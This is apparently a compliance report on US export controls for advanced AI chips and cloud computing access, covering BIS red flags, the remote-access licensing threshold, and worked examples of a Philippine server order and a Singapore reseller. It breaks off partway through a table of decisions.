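A buyer that is not listed may still be owned by a listed party. The ownership rule that BIS suspended in November 2025 would extend the restrictions on listed parties to foreign companies in which they own 50 percent or more. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. Until then, the restrictions generally apply only to the listed parties. But Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule One Year Effective November 10* notes that BIS still expects exporters to assess red flags when they deal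 with an unlisted subsidiary. A seller that takes an order in December 2026 for delivery in February 2027 should find out the buyer's ownership percentages when it takes the order, in case the rule returns before the servers ship.

The two remaining flags are about how the customer will use the chips. A data center raises the first if it cannot affirm that it has the electricity, cooling and space to run them. Idle servers earn nothing, so a buyer with nowhere to run them may intend to send them elsewhere. A cloud provider, wherever it is located, raises the second if it cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

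### The seven due diligence actions

BIS says companies should take these actions for new customers and when they evaluate cloud providers. It particularly emphasizes customers outside Country Group A:1, whose members are mostly US allies.

Three of the actions require research. The seller finds out when the customer was incorporated, because a date after October 2022 deserves attention. It traces the customer's ownership to see whether any company involved has its headquarters or ultimate parent in a country of concern. It also considers whether the order fits the end user's business.

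BIS also wants the seller to tell the customer, before they do any business, that the chips are subject to the EAR and would need a license to be sent to certain countries. A customer told this will find it harder to plead ignorance later. The seller should also ask in advance for an end-user certification, a signed statement that identifies every party to the transaction and the intended use. In it, the customer promises not to pass on the chips for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

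The last two actions concern the data center. The seller asks it to attest in writing that the end user is authorized to operate there and that the site can run the type of server ordered. BIS recommends, as a best practice, confirming these statements through a site visit or an independent certified auditor. The seller should also determine whether the data center can run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips. BIS wants extra scrutiny of such sites because they could provide enough computing power to train AI models for companies from countries of concern.

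A site of that size is no longer unusual. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), 24% of the facilities surveyed had at least 30 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment, up from 12% in 2023.

#### Information to collect

BIS also suggests what a customer form should contain:

- the customer's name, address, contact details, website, line of business and role in the transaction, with a copy of the business license if the customer is new
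- what the customer will do with the items: use them, keep them in stock (and whether they are then likely to leave the country), resell them to a named buyer, rent out their computing power, or something else
- the end user's name and address, if the end user is someone else
- the delivery and installation addresses
- the location of the headquarters, or of the ultimate parent's headquarters, for both the customer and the end user
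- the items and their export classification numbers
- from a cloud provider, an attestation that it is not giving companies from countries of concern access to the chips for training AI models
- an attestation that the customer will comply with the EAR and pass its requirements on to later buyers
- a signature, with the signer's name, title, phone number, email address and the date

The seller then has to read the answers for red flags. BIS mentions a phone number that does not match the country where the customer is supposed to be, and a line of business that does not fit the goods. A customer's unwillingness to sign one of the attestations may also be a red flag.

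Some refusals have an innocent explanation. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), customers in China may not be able to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. The law firm suggests that each side could instead promise to share whatever accurate information the other needs to comply with its own laws, though it says this makes the contract less certain. It also warns that recent enforcement cases have made clear that a signed statement cannot by itself overcome other signs of a violation.

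### An order for the checks

BIS does not set an order for the checks, but those the seller can do at a desk are a sensible place to start because they are cheap and give the seller something to compare with the customer's answers. A seller that has already found the parent company in a public register will notice if the customer leaves it out.

1. Classify the items and find out whether they need a license for the destination.
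2. Look up the customer's purchase history and date of incorporation.
3. Screen every name and address against the government lists, look at the addresses on a map, and read the website in each language.
4. Trace the ownership through public registers as far as they go.
5. Calculate how much electricity the order needs and compare it with the site's capacity.
6. Send the customer the export-control notice, the information form and the end-user certification, with questions about anything the first five steps turned up.
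7. Get the data center's attestation, and confirm it with a visit or an audit.

The seller should repeat the list screening just before shipment, because the government may have added names since the order came in. Steps 6 and 7 can take weeks, especially if the seller has to send an engineer abroad, but the seller can skip both steps if the desk checks already rule out the sale.

### An invented order for 2,000 GPUs

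Suppose that in December 2026 a US server maker receives an order for 2,000 NVIDIA B300 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The order consists of 250 servers with eight GPUs each. The buyer is a data-center company incorporated in the Philippines in February 2026. It plans to rent out computing power and has leased a hall south of Manila with a stated capacity of 4 megawatts. The hall is on a 20-megawatt campus that the buyer shares with other companies.

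The seller begins with the license question. The Philippines is not in one of the country groups for which the chips need a license, nor is it one of the five countries added in November 2026. Unless the buyer turns out to have a parent in a country of concern, or the seller learns that it will supply a lot of computing power to companies from such countries, the sale needs no license. (For a similar company in Malaysia, the seller would have to apply for one, and it could use the same file to support the application.)

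A seller has reason to be careful with B300s because a Chinese company is unlikely to get a license for them and so has a motive to obtain them through another country. When BIS (2026) opened case-by-case review to some chips bound for China in January, it set a ceiling of 21,000 on total processing performance. NVIDIA rates a server with eight B300s at 108 petaflops, or 108,000 trillion operations per second, for four-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bit length, four, gives a total processing performance of 432,000 per server, or 54,000 per GPU.

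The next three steps give mixed results. The buyer is ten months old, and its registered office is a virtual office in Manila. The Chinese version of its short website lists a sales contact in Shenzhen who does not appear on the English version. The order form names a freight forwarder as the ultimate consignee. None of the names or addresses matches a government list. The Philippine register shows that a company in the British Virgin Islands owns 70% of the buyer, and the seller cannot find out from public records who owns that company.

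#### The power calculation

According to NVIDIA, a B300 server uses 14.5 kilowatts, with a maximum of 15. The 250 servers therefore need about 3.6 megawatts (250 × 14.5 kilowatts).

The seller can check this figure against the makers' designs for whole racks. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* puts four servers in a rack that uses about 56 kilowatts, and Supermicro gives 60 kilowatts for a rack of four. The order would fill 62.5 such racks, which would use 3.5 megawatts by NVIDIA's figure and 3.75 by Supermicro's. Network switches, storage and management computers need additional racks and power.

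A data center also uses electricity for cooling and loses some in its own equipment. Operators measure this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the site's total energy use to the energy used by the computing equipment. The average was 1.52 in Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), and new large sites often report 1.3 or lower. A small site in a hot country may well have a PUE above 1.3.

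| Basis for the estimate | 250 servers alone | Whole site at a PUE of 1.3 | Whole site at a PUE of 1.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's rack design (56 kW for four servers) | 3.50 MW | 4.55 MW | 5.32 MW |
| NVIDIA's usual figure (14.5 kW per server) | 3.63 MW | 4.71 MW | 5.51 MW |
| NVIDIA's maximum and Supermicro's rack (15 kW per server) | 3.75 MW | 4.88 MW | 5.70 MW |

Whether the order fits depends on what the buyer means by 4 megawatts. If it means power for computing equipment, the servers fit, with a quarter to half a megawatt left for switches and storage. If it means the total electricity supply to the hall, the order is too big. At a PUE of 1.3, a 4-megawatt supply leaves about 3.1 megawatts for equipment, enough for 212 servers. The hall couldn't power the other 38 servers, which hold 304 GPUs.

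A buyer whose data center can run only most of an order might truthfully say yes when asked if it has the infrastructure for this type of server, while the surplus goes somewhere else. The seller should ask what the data center's capacity is in megawatts and whether that figure includes cooling.

Cooling, floor strength and power per rack also limit what a hall can hold. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so the cooling system has to remove about 3.6 megawatts of it from the servers alone. The floor has to bear about 670 kilograms of servers in each rack of four. Many halls cannot deliver 56 or 60 kilowatts to one rack. The buyer could spread the servers over more racks, as NVIDIA's design allows, but at one server per rack it would need space for 250 racks instead of 63.

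The order is well below the 10 megawatts at which BIS wants extra scrutiny. It would take about 5,500 B300s to reach that level. But BIS applies the threshold to the data center, not the order, and the campus has 20 megawatts. BIS does not explain how to treat a hall that one tenant leases on a larger site. A cautious seller would apply the extra scrutiny and find out whether the buyer has leased, or has an option on, any of the other halls.

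#### What the seller asks for

After the desk checks, six of the eleven red flags apply and another is unclear.

| Red flag | Result of the desk checks | What the seller asks for |
|---|---|---|
| No controlled AI chips before October 2022 | Applies, because the buyer did not exist | Proof of financing, business plan, founders' work history |
| Significant increase since October 2022 | Does not apply | Nothing |
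| Home address only | Does not apply | Nothing |
| Little online presence, or differing websites | Applies, because of the Shenzhen contact | The contact's contract and an explanation |
| Unknown installation address or headquarters | Applies, because the ultimate owner is unknown | Ownership chart and share registers |
| Consignee with an unrelated business | Applies, because of the freight forwarder | Corrected shipping documents |
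| Address close to a listed party's | Does not apply | Nothing, but screen again before shipment |
| End user without premises of its own | Applies, because of the virtual office | Lease of the hall and evidence of staff |
| Purchaser in a country that needs a license | Does not apply | Nothing |
| Data center without enough power, cooling or space | Unclear, because 4 MW has two possible meanings | Electricity agreement, cooling design, power per rack |
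| Cloud users possibly headquartered in China | Applies until the buyer affirms otherwise | User attestation and signed customer contracts |

The buyer can resolve some of these red flags quickly. It explains that the freight forwarder will only clear the servers through customs, and it changes the order to list the forwarder as an intermediate consignee and the leased hall as the final destination. The lease and payroll records for nine engineers make the virtual office look like a normal way for a new company to save money. The campus operator attests that the buyer may operate in the hall, that the 4 megawatts are for computing equipment alone, and that each rack can draw 60 kilowatts. It encloses the electrical drawings.

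No document can remove the flag on purchase history, because the buyer bought no chips before October 2022. The seller can only judge whether the company makes sense as a business. A bank's confirmation of a loan and the founders' previous jobs at a telecom company suggest that it does, while a deposit from an unrelated company in Hong Kong would count against it.

The share register shows that a single investor, who lives in Hong Kong, owns the British Virgin Islands company. Hong Kong is part of China for export-control purposes, as Morrison Foerster notes. But the license requirement depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent *company* has its headquarters, and the investor, as an individual, has no headquarters. The buyer's lawyers argue that the company is Philippine because its managers work in Manila.

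They may be right, but the seller should still investigate. In the November 2026 rule, BIS expects chip exporters to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by "persons" in countries of concern, and "persons" can include individuals. The seller could ask for the board minutes and the shareholders' agreement to see who appoints the managers, and could also check whether the investor owns or works for a company in China. If the investor holds the shares on behalf of a Chinese company, that company may be the real parent, in which case the sale would need a license. The investor's denial of such an arrangement is weak evidence.

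The Shenzhen contact turns out to be a sales agent, through whom the buyer has already signed one customer. That customer is a games company in Guangzhou that will rent 20 of the servers to run chatbot characters. The buyer is willing to sign the attestation BIS suggests for cloud providers, which says it will not provide computing power for training AI models on behalf of companies from countries of concern. The buyer can sign this truthfully because the games company will be running a model that is already trained.

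The red flag still applies, however. A provider raises it if it cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China, whatever they do with the chips, so the flag is broader than the attestation in that respect. The attestation is broader in another, since it covers all the countries of concern and the flag covers only China. A seller that uses only BIS's suggested wording could therefore have a complete set of signed forms and an unresolved red flag. It is better to ask separately who the users are and what they will do.

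The size of the games company's contract also matters. Twenty servers have a total processing performance of 8.64 million, below the November rule's threshold of 12 million, but eight more would take the buyer over it. The full order comes to 108 million, nine times the threshold, so the buyer could exceed the threshold by renting out just over a tenth of the servers it wants to buy.

#### The visit

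An engineer from the server maker, or an auditor, then visits the hall before shipment to confirm that it exists, that the transformers and chillers match the drawings, and that there is room for the racks. The visit would expose a buyer that had rented an empty warehouse to look legitimate. It is much less useful against a buyer that has a real data center but plans to run only some of the servers there.

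A second visit, after installation, would be better for that purpose because the visitor could count the servers and compare their serial numbers with the shipping records. BIS recommends site visits but does not say when to make them or how often, so the seller would need to put the right to return into the sales contract. Once the buyer has paid and taken delivery, it has little reason to agree to an inspection that the contract does not mention.

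Even a perfect inspection would not show who uses the servers. All 250 could be in the hall, in the right racks and with the right serial numbers, while companies in China used them over the internet. The buyer has a contract for 20 servers and is still looking for customers for the other 230. It can promise to turn some customers away, but in December 2026 it does not know who its customers will be.

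## Checking a cloud customer

Until November 2026, a data center like the one in the Philippine example could have rented most of its servers to Chinese companies without asking BIS. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one abroad, unless the catch-all controls on weapons and military intelligence applied.

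The opinion fits the ordinary meaning of an export, because a cloud customer sends data to a server and gets results back while the chips stay in the data center. BIS took a similar view of software, saying that a US company could let people abroad use a program on its server without exporting the program, so long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

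By 2026 Chinese companies were using this route on a large scale. Parekh (2026), in the personal newsletter *AI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that giant data centers in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh argues that the US government had mostly chosen this arrangement. As a result, the 2025 red flag on cloud users headquartered in China covered many customers whom a provider could lawfully serve.

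### What section 744.24 requires

The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. BIS said the rule was meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. It does this by regulating what the chips are used for, requiring a license for data centers that provide more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP) to companies from countries of concern.

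Wiley says that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 position but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it. Some summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe the rule as treating remote access itself as an export, which is a useful shorthand but not quite accurate. The difference matters for data centers in the United States, because chips that stay in the country are not exported, reexported or transferred abroad. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from China.

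#### Who needs the license, and when

The chip seller's duty depends on what the seller knows at the time of the sale. If it has no reason to expect that the data center will serve companies from countries of concern on this scale, section 744.24 does not require it to get a license. If the data center takes on such customers later, BIS requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to get a license. As with the 2025 policy statement, this applies even if the chips do not move.

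This also applies to a company that was not part of the original sale, as Morrison Foerster explains. A firm that buys used servers from a bankrupt data center is therefore bound by the same restriction, even if the servers were built abroad and contain few US parts. The EAR often exempts foreign-made goods with a small enough share of US content, but that exemption is not available here.

#### Which customers count

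The headquarters and ultimate-parent test for chip buyers also applies to cloud customers, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese, while a French company's office in Shanghai does not. The provider also has to apply this test to customers who get access indirectly, for example through a reseller.

Finding the ultimate parent can be difficult. The US-China Business Council, a trade group, described a similar problem with an ownership rule that BIS has since suspended. In its *Affiliates Rule Comment November 13* (2025), it told BIS that companies were suspending transactions while they tried to verify many layers of ownership in places "where reliable data is unattainable". The group's members trade with China, so it had an interest in a weaker rule. The headquarters test is also easier in one way, because a provider does not have to calculate ownership percentages.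 But the provider still has to trace ownership to the top of the chain, and if the chain ends at a shell company with secret owners, it cannot tell where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

#### Recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems" because it did not think that they posed the same threat to national security.

The exception depends on what the customer does with the chips, which a provider may have trouble seeing. A Chinese social media company might use the same servers to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. A provider that relies on the exception would be safer giving the recommender system its own servers and using the contract to limit what they can be used for. It would also need a way to detect other uses.

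AI work other than training also counts toward the threshold. The May 2025 policy statement addressed training, but BIS justifies the November rule by citing the danger of "training or running" advanced models. The Guangzhou games company's 20 servers therefore count, although they only run a finished model.

#### Existing services

BIS gave existing services 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, so a provider that waits to see whether BIS revises it would have little time left to get one.

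Some companies have apparently decided to leave the business. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule came out. These are early reports, and the remote-access control may not explain all of the delays and cancellations. The same rule requires licenses for most chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which would delay projects there even without Chinese tenants.

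### The threshold in chips and megawatts

A provider can work out how many chips it takes to pass 12,000,000 TPP from the manufacturer's specifications. NVIDIA's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second. Multiplying by the bit length gives its TPP:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So 757 H100s are just below the threshold and 758 are above it. This assumes that a provider adds up the TPP of every chip, as license applicants had to do under the regulations as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile in August 2026.

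An older BIS figure supports the result for a single chip. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave many countries a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, or about 15,800 TPP each.

A provider can easily get the calculation wrong by using an advertised speed. NVIDIA also quotes 3,958 trillion operations per second for the H100, which assumes the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zero. The regulations use the lower figure. A provider using the higher one would wrongly conclude that it reached the threshold at 379 chips.

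The B300 from the Philippine example has a TPP of 54,000, so 223 of them are enough to pass the threshold. A server with eight H100s uses up to 10.2 kilowatts, compared with about 14.5 for one with eight B300s.

| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | 15,832 | 54,000 |
| Chips needed to pass the threshold | 758 | 223 |
| Servers needed to hold them | 95 | 28 |
| Power for those servers | 0.97 MW | 0.41 MW |
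| Power for the whole site at a PUE of 1.3 | 1.26 MW | 0.53 MW |
| Servers that 10 MW can run | 980 | 689 |
| TPP of those servers | 124 million | 298 million |
| Share of them that passes the threshold | about 10% | about 4% |

The last three rows compare the threshold with the 10 megawatts at which BIS recommended extra scrutiny in 2025. The 10 megawatts refer to a data center's total capacity, whoever its customers are, while the new threshold counts only the computing power it provides to companies from countries of concern. A 100-megawatt data center without such customers is therefore below the threshold, but a half-megawatt room full of B300s could be above it if a Chinese company rented the whole room.

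A provider that used the 2025 figure to decide which sites need extra scrutiny would therefore skip a 5-megawatt site, even though it can hold more than 300 B300 servers, 11 times the number needed to exceed the threshold.

The threshold is fixed in TPP, so the number of chips it allows falls with each new generation. It allows especially few B300s because that chip's TPP comes from four-bit arithmetic. Developers mostly train models with eight-bit or sixteen-bit numbers. At those precisions, the B300's TPP would be 36,000, and a provider could rent out 333 of them.

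#### How much the threshold allows

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a buyer could have received up to 26,900,000 TPP a year through a license exception for small orders. BIS considered such amounts no significant risk to national security, according to an earlier Wiley bulletin, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. The new threshold is less than half that amount. But the exception was never open to companies from countries of concern, so the lower figure does not mean BIS changed its mind about how much computing power is dangerous.

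A company can still do a substantial amount of training below the threshold. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. The same run would take about five months on 757 H100s, which would be too slow for a company trying to match the newest models.

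TPP measures speed, so a threshold based on it ignores how long the customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that rents 760 H100s for an afternoon puts the provider over the limit, on a literal reading, while one that rents 750 all year does not, even though it gets thousands of times more computation out of them.

It is not entirely clear whether a provider should count each customer's use separately or add customers together. In the rule's preamble, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" from a country of concern and in others to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese customers renting 30 B300s each would together exceed the threshold, though none would come close alone. A cautious provider would add up their use.

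It would also have to count its connected sites together, because the threshold applies across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Most large cloud providers connect their sites this way. The law firm suggests that they consider separating the computing power that serves customers from countries of concern from the rest of their capacity, and it recommends that companies comment on how BIS calculates the total.

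None of these checks catches a customer that divides its work among unrelated providers. It could rent 200 B300s from each of four companies and stay below the threshold at each, because a cloud provider has no way to learn what its customer rents elsewhere. Banks have the same problem with customers who split a large cash deposit into small ones to avoid a report, although a bank can see the deposits made at all its own branches.

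### Why a tenant is harder to check than a shipment

A company selling servers can look up the delivery address and send an engineer there to count them. A cloud provider's servers are in its own data center, so their location provides no information about the customer. The provider may know only the customer's name, email address and payment card details.

The seller also makes its main decision once, before the servers ship, while a cloud customer's use can change at any time. A customer might rent four servers in March, use none in April and ask for 30 in May. If the customer is from a country of concern, the last request could create a new license requirement. No one can get a license on the spot, so the provider has to set a limit for each customer in advance and program its systems to refuse anything above it.

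Resellers are probably the hardest customers to check. A reseller rents servers in bulk and divides them among its own customers, sometimes through another reseller. The provider sees one account, one payment and perhaps one network address, while dozens of companies use the chips. BIS's phrase "direct or indirect access" means the provider is responsible for counting those companies too, even though only the reseller deals with them directly.

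A cloud provider does have some advantages over a seller. It can switch off an account the same day it learns that the customer lied, whereas a server maker has already shipped the servers. The provider's billing system also records how much the customer used, and the provider can raise a new customer's limit gradually, after it has had time to check who the customer is.

BIS expects providers to use such opportunities but is vague about how. The November rule calls for "robust" due diligence on customers. In January 2026, when BIS began reviewing exports of some less powerful chips to China case by case, it wanted the recipients to have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. A provider can infer that a signed form is not enough, but not how much more it should do.

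### The 2024 proposal for US cloud providers

Before the November rule, the Commerce Department's most detailed description of a cloud provider's checks was a proposal of January 29, 2024, titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. It came from two executive orders, one from January 2021 on foreign hackers who rent US servers to launch attacks and one from October 2023 on AI.

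The proposal would have required US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to run a customer identification program, much as banks do, and to make sure that their foreign resellers ran one too. For each foreign customer, a provider would have collected:

- the name and address
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to access the account

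A provider would also have had to verify the identity of the customer and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. It would separately have had to report to Commerce when it knew that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

A provider could have asked Commerce for an exemption from the identification requirements if it set up an "abuse deterrence program." Under the program, the provider would identify the red flags relevant to its accounts, create ways to detect them, respond to those it found, and update the program as risks changed.

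Banks and many lenders must follow the same four steps under the Federal Trade Commission's Red Flags Rule, which is meant to prevent identity theft. The rule gives 26 examples of red flags, such as an identity document that looks forged or a sudden change in how a customer uses an account. A company doesn't have to adopt all of them, but it must write a program suited to its business, get its board or a board committee to approve it, and keep it up to date.

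In the EAR, red flags mainly serve as evidence of knowledge. The FTC rule instead requires a company to have a red-flag program, so a company without one can break the law even if no thief ever opens an account. The company has more to decide at the start, because it selects its own red flags, but it knows what the regulator will ask to see. The 2024 proposal would also have given providers the exemption in return for that work.

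The FTC model may suit identity theft better than the chip trade. A victim of identity theft eventually notices a strange bill and complains, and the bank learns from the complaint which of its red flags worked. When a Chinese company rents chips through a front company, both the customer and the reseller want to keep it secret, so a provider could run its program for years without learning whether it had missed anyone.

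The proposal appears never to have become final. Commerce took comments until April 29, 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the AI order that had called for the reports on training, but not the 2021 order on hackers. The November 2026 rule did not adopt the proposal. That rule amends the EAR, while the proposal would have created a separate set of regulations.

The proposal would have covered US data centers, which section 744.24 does not cover if their chips never leave the country. A Chinese company renting servers in Virginia would have had to identify itself and its owners. A US provider may ask for the same information, but the proposal does not currently require it to.

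### The signals a provider can see

A provider that wants a list of warning signs has to compile one from several documents, most of which the government wrote for other purposes.

| Signal | Where official documents mention it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and headquarters | The 2025 red-flag list; the November 2026 rule; the 2024 proposal, for beneficial owners | Shell companies and nominees can hide the real parent |
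| Payment | The March 2023 joint note, which lists strange payments; the 2024 proposal, as information to collect | A reseller pays for all of its customers |
| Access location | The March 2023 joint note, for an internet address that does not match the customer's stated location; the 2024 proposal | Customers can disguise their location, and honest employees travel |
| Scale of use | The November 2026 rule, through its threshold | A customer can split its use among providers |
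| Type of work | The 2025 attestation on training; the November 2026 exception for recommender systems | The provider may be unable to see it |

Ownership is the most useful of these because the law depends on it directly. The others mostly help a provider decide whose ownership to investigate. For example, if a company in Dubai pays for servers from a bank account in Hong Kong, the provider has good reason to ask for its share register, though the payment does not make it a Chinese company.

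Access location is of limited use because the legal test is where the company has its headquarters, and its employees can log in from anywhere. A provider that blocked Chinese internet addresses would miss a Chinese company's engineers working from its Singapore office. It would also turn away the French company's engineers in Shanghai, even though section 744.24 does not count their employer. Customers can also route their traffic through a server in a third country, which takes a few minutes to set up.

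Scale of use is harder to fake, because the provider measures it for billing. A large group of connected chips that runs near full power for weeks is probably training a model. A group whose load rises in the morning and falls at night is more likely answering users' requests. These patterns are only rough guides, because a company can train in short bursts, and a chatbot with users around the world may be busy at all hours.

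How much more a provider can see depends on what it sells. If it offers a finished service where customers upload training data, it knows what kind of job each customer runs. But many large AI customers prefer "bare metal", where they rent the entire machine and install their own software, and the provider sees little beyond electricity use and network traffic. Some newer chips can also keep data encrypted while processing it, so that the machine's owner cannot read it.

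### Privacy and contract limits

Cloud providers commonly promise in their contracts not to look at a customer's data except to run the service. Customers have good reasons to insist on this, since an AI company's model may be its most valuable possession. A provider that wants to inspect a workload, or even ask a customer to describe it, should reserve the right to do so in the original contract.

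The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits companies that offer computing services to the public from volunteering customer records to the government. Exceptions include emergencies and customer consent, and the government can demand records through a subpoena or court order. So if a BIS agent informally asks for a tenant's access logs, the provider may have to refuse. A consent clause in the contract would make it easier to cooperate.

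In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation protects people, not companies, but the names of a customer's owners and the internet addresses of its employees can be personal data. A provider may process such data to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so a US export rule does not qualify. The provider would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, and show that it collects no more than it needs. Checking who owns the customer should pass that test fairly easily, but storing every employee's login history for years might not.

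China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese customer that refuses to supply records may therefore be obeying Chinese law. The same may be true of a customer that refuses to acknowledge US export controls in a contract.

These limits mostly concern what customers do with the chips. They interfere much less with checks on ownership, payment and quantity, because a provider needs most of that information to bill the customer.

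### A reseller asks for 40 servers

Suppose the Philippine company gets its 250 B300 servers and starts renting them out in the spring of 2027. The games company in Guangzhou rents 20 of them, with a combined TPP of 8.64 million. A reseller in Singapore then asks to rent 40 more by the month for customers it describes as regional software companies.

Counting the games company's servers, the provider can supply only seven more to companies from countries of concern without a license. It would need a license if just a fifth of the reseller's order went to such companies, so it cannot treat the reseller as a single Singaporean customer. Choosing not to ask who the end users are would look like self-blinding.

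The reseller names five customers. Four are plainly based in Japan, Vietnam, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The fifth, which wants 12 servers, is an AI start-up that two engineers founded in Hangzhou in 2023. It moved its head office to Singapore last year.

The provider's total stays at 8.64 million if the start-up's headquarters are really in Singapore and it has no Chinese parent, but rises to 13.8 million if the headquarters are still in Hangzhou. The provider asks where the directors meet, where the senior managers work and who owns the shares. It learns that the chief executive lives in Singapore, most of the engineers are still in Hangzhou, and a Chinese investment fund owns a minority stake.

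The other signals don't help much. The reseller pays the bill, so there is no payment to examine. During a one-week trial, most logins come from Hangzhou, where the provider already knew the engineers were. The servers run at full power day and night, which suggests training, but the start-up could lawfully train a model if it is a Singaporean company with no military customers.

The provider could avoid the headquarters question by treating the start-up as Chinese and cutting the games company's allocation to 15 servers. The two customers would then have 27 servers between them, just under the threshold. The provider would have to program that limit into its systems and require the reseller to report any new customer before giving that customer access. It would still have to consider what the start-up's model is for, because the older controls on weapons and military intelligence have no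 minimum size.

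## What to do when a red flag appears

The server maker in the Philippine example was left unsure about an investor in Hong Kong, and the cloud provider was unsure where a start-up was really headquartered. Under BIS's six steps, both firms have to inquire, but each needs its own procedure for deciding whether the answers are good enough.

### Pausing, asking and checking

The firm first puts the transaction on hold. The hold should cover shipping, installation and technical help, and only someone outside the sales team should be able to lift it. Otherwise the servers may ship while a compliance officer is still waiting for a reply.

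A seller may need to place a hold long after a sale. Two of BIS's general red flags concern requests to service, install or upgrade equipment. One applies when the equipment's license history is uncertain, for instance because the user probably could not have obtained the license the equipment needed. The other applies when a third party has altered the equipment for a more advanced use that would normally need a license. If an engineer in Shenzhen asked for a spare part for one of the Philippine buyer's servers, the server maker should find out how the server got there before sending anything.

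Cloud providers have to be more careful when pausing service, because shutting off a live customer can destroy its work and may breach the contract. If the doubt is about ownership, the provider can usually keep the current service running but refuse the customer new servers. But if the provider already has good evidence that the current service is unlawful, it has to stop it.

The firm then asks the customer for an explanation. It is better to ask who will install the servers, which racks they will go in and when the power will be on, because the firm can check the answers. "Will you send the servers to China?" is a poor question, since a dishonest customer will say no. However, if a federal agent has already contacted the firm about this customer, the firm should speak to the agent first, since questioning the customer could alert a suspect.

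Independent confirmation comes from a source the customer does not control, such as a company register, the electricity utility or an auditor whom the seller chooses and pays. The seller should look up the contact details itself, because a customer can supply an accomplice's phone number.

Before shipping anything, the firm records what raised the flag, what it asked and learned, who made the decision, and why. The EAR generally require firms to keep export records for five years. Hughes Hubbard expected chip suppliers to consider how the facts might look to US authorities, as well as what they actually knew. If investigators find that the servers ended up in China, a record written at the time is the best way to answer them.

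### Why a signed assurance may not be enough

BIS lets a firm rely on its customer's statements, and repeat them in its own export documents, "unless red flags oblige you to take verification steps". A signed assurance is less useful once a red flag appears, because it comes from the customer whose honesty is in doubt, and a shell company that plans to disappear loses nothing by signing a false one.

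According to MassPoint, BIS's guidance to financial institutions means that they too may not rely unreasonably on a customer's claim to comply with export rules, such as when they have reason to know the claim is false.

The seller should still get the customer's signature, which commits the customer to a story the seller can check. The contract can let the seller cancel the order if that story changes.

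Good evidence is hard to produce if the suspicion is true. A diverter can easily sign a promise, but it would struggle to get a utility to confirm a 4-megawatt connection that does not exist. For the start-up that moved from Hangzhou to Singapore, a certificate of tax residence would help, because Singapore's tax authority looks at where a company's directors control it. The certificate would not be conclusive, because the authority relies partly on what the company tells it and applies a different test from the EAR's.

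The evidence also has to address the particular flag. One BIS red flag is a new customer whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. Another is a new customer that asks for a product the seller designed for a company that is now listed. In both cases, BIS suspects that the new customer has taken over the listed company's work. A business license and a lease don't address that suspicion, because they only prove that the customer exists. The seller needs to know why the customer wants that design and what happened to the listed company's project.

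BIS specifies how to resolve only a few of the flags. If a chip factory has a bridge to a more advanced one, a BIS advisory opinion resolves the flag. Another flag depends partly on whether a chip has more than 50 billion transistors, and BIS gives the factory two ways to count them. The factory can multiply the transistor density of its manufacturing process by the chip's area, which may greatly overestimate the count. If the result is not below the limit, the factory can get a better estimate from the design file.

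Sellers and cloud providers can also handle other flags by assuming the worst about an uncertain fact and checking whether the transaction would still be lawful. The cloud provider did this when it considered counting the start-up as Chinese and keeping the total below the threshold. This method does not work for the Hong Kong investor, because if a Chinese company is behind the investor, the seller needs a license for even one B300.

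### Proceeding, refusing, applying or asking BIS

| Decision | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Independent evidence explains the flag | BIS may later disagree |
| Refuse | The customer will not answer, or its answers conflict | The firm loses the sale, and the buyer may try another seller |
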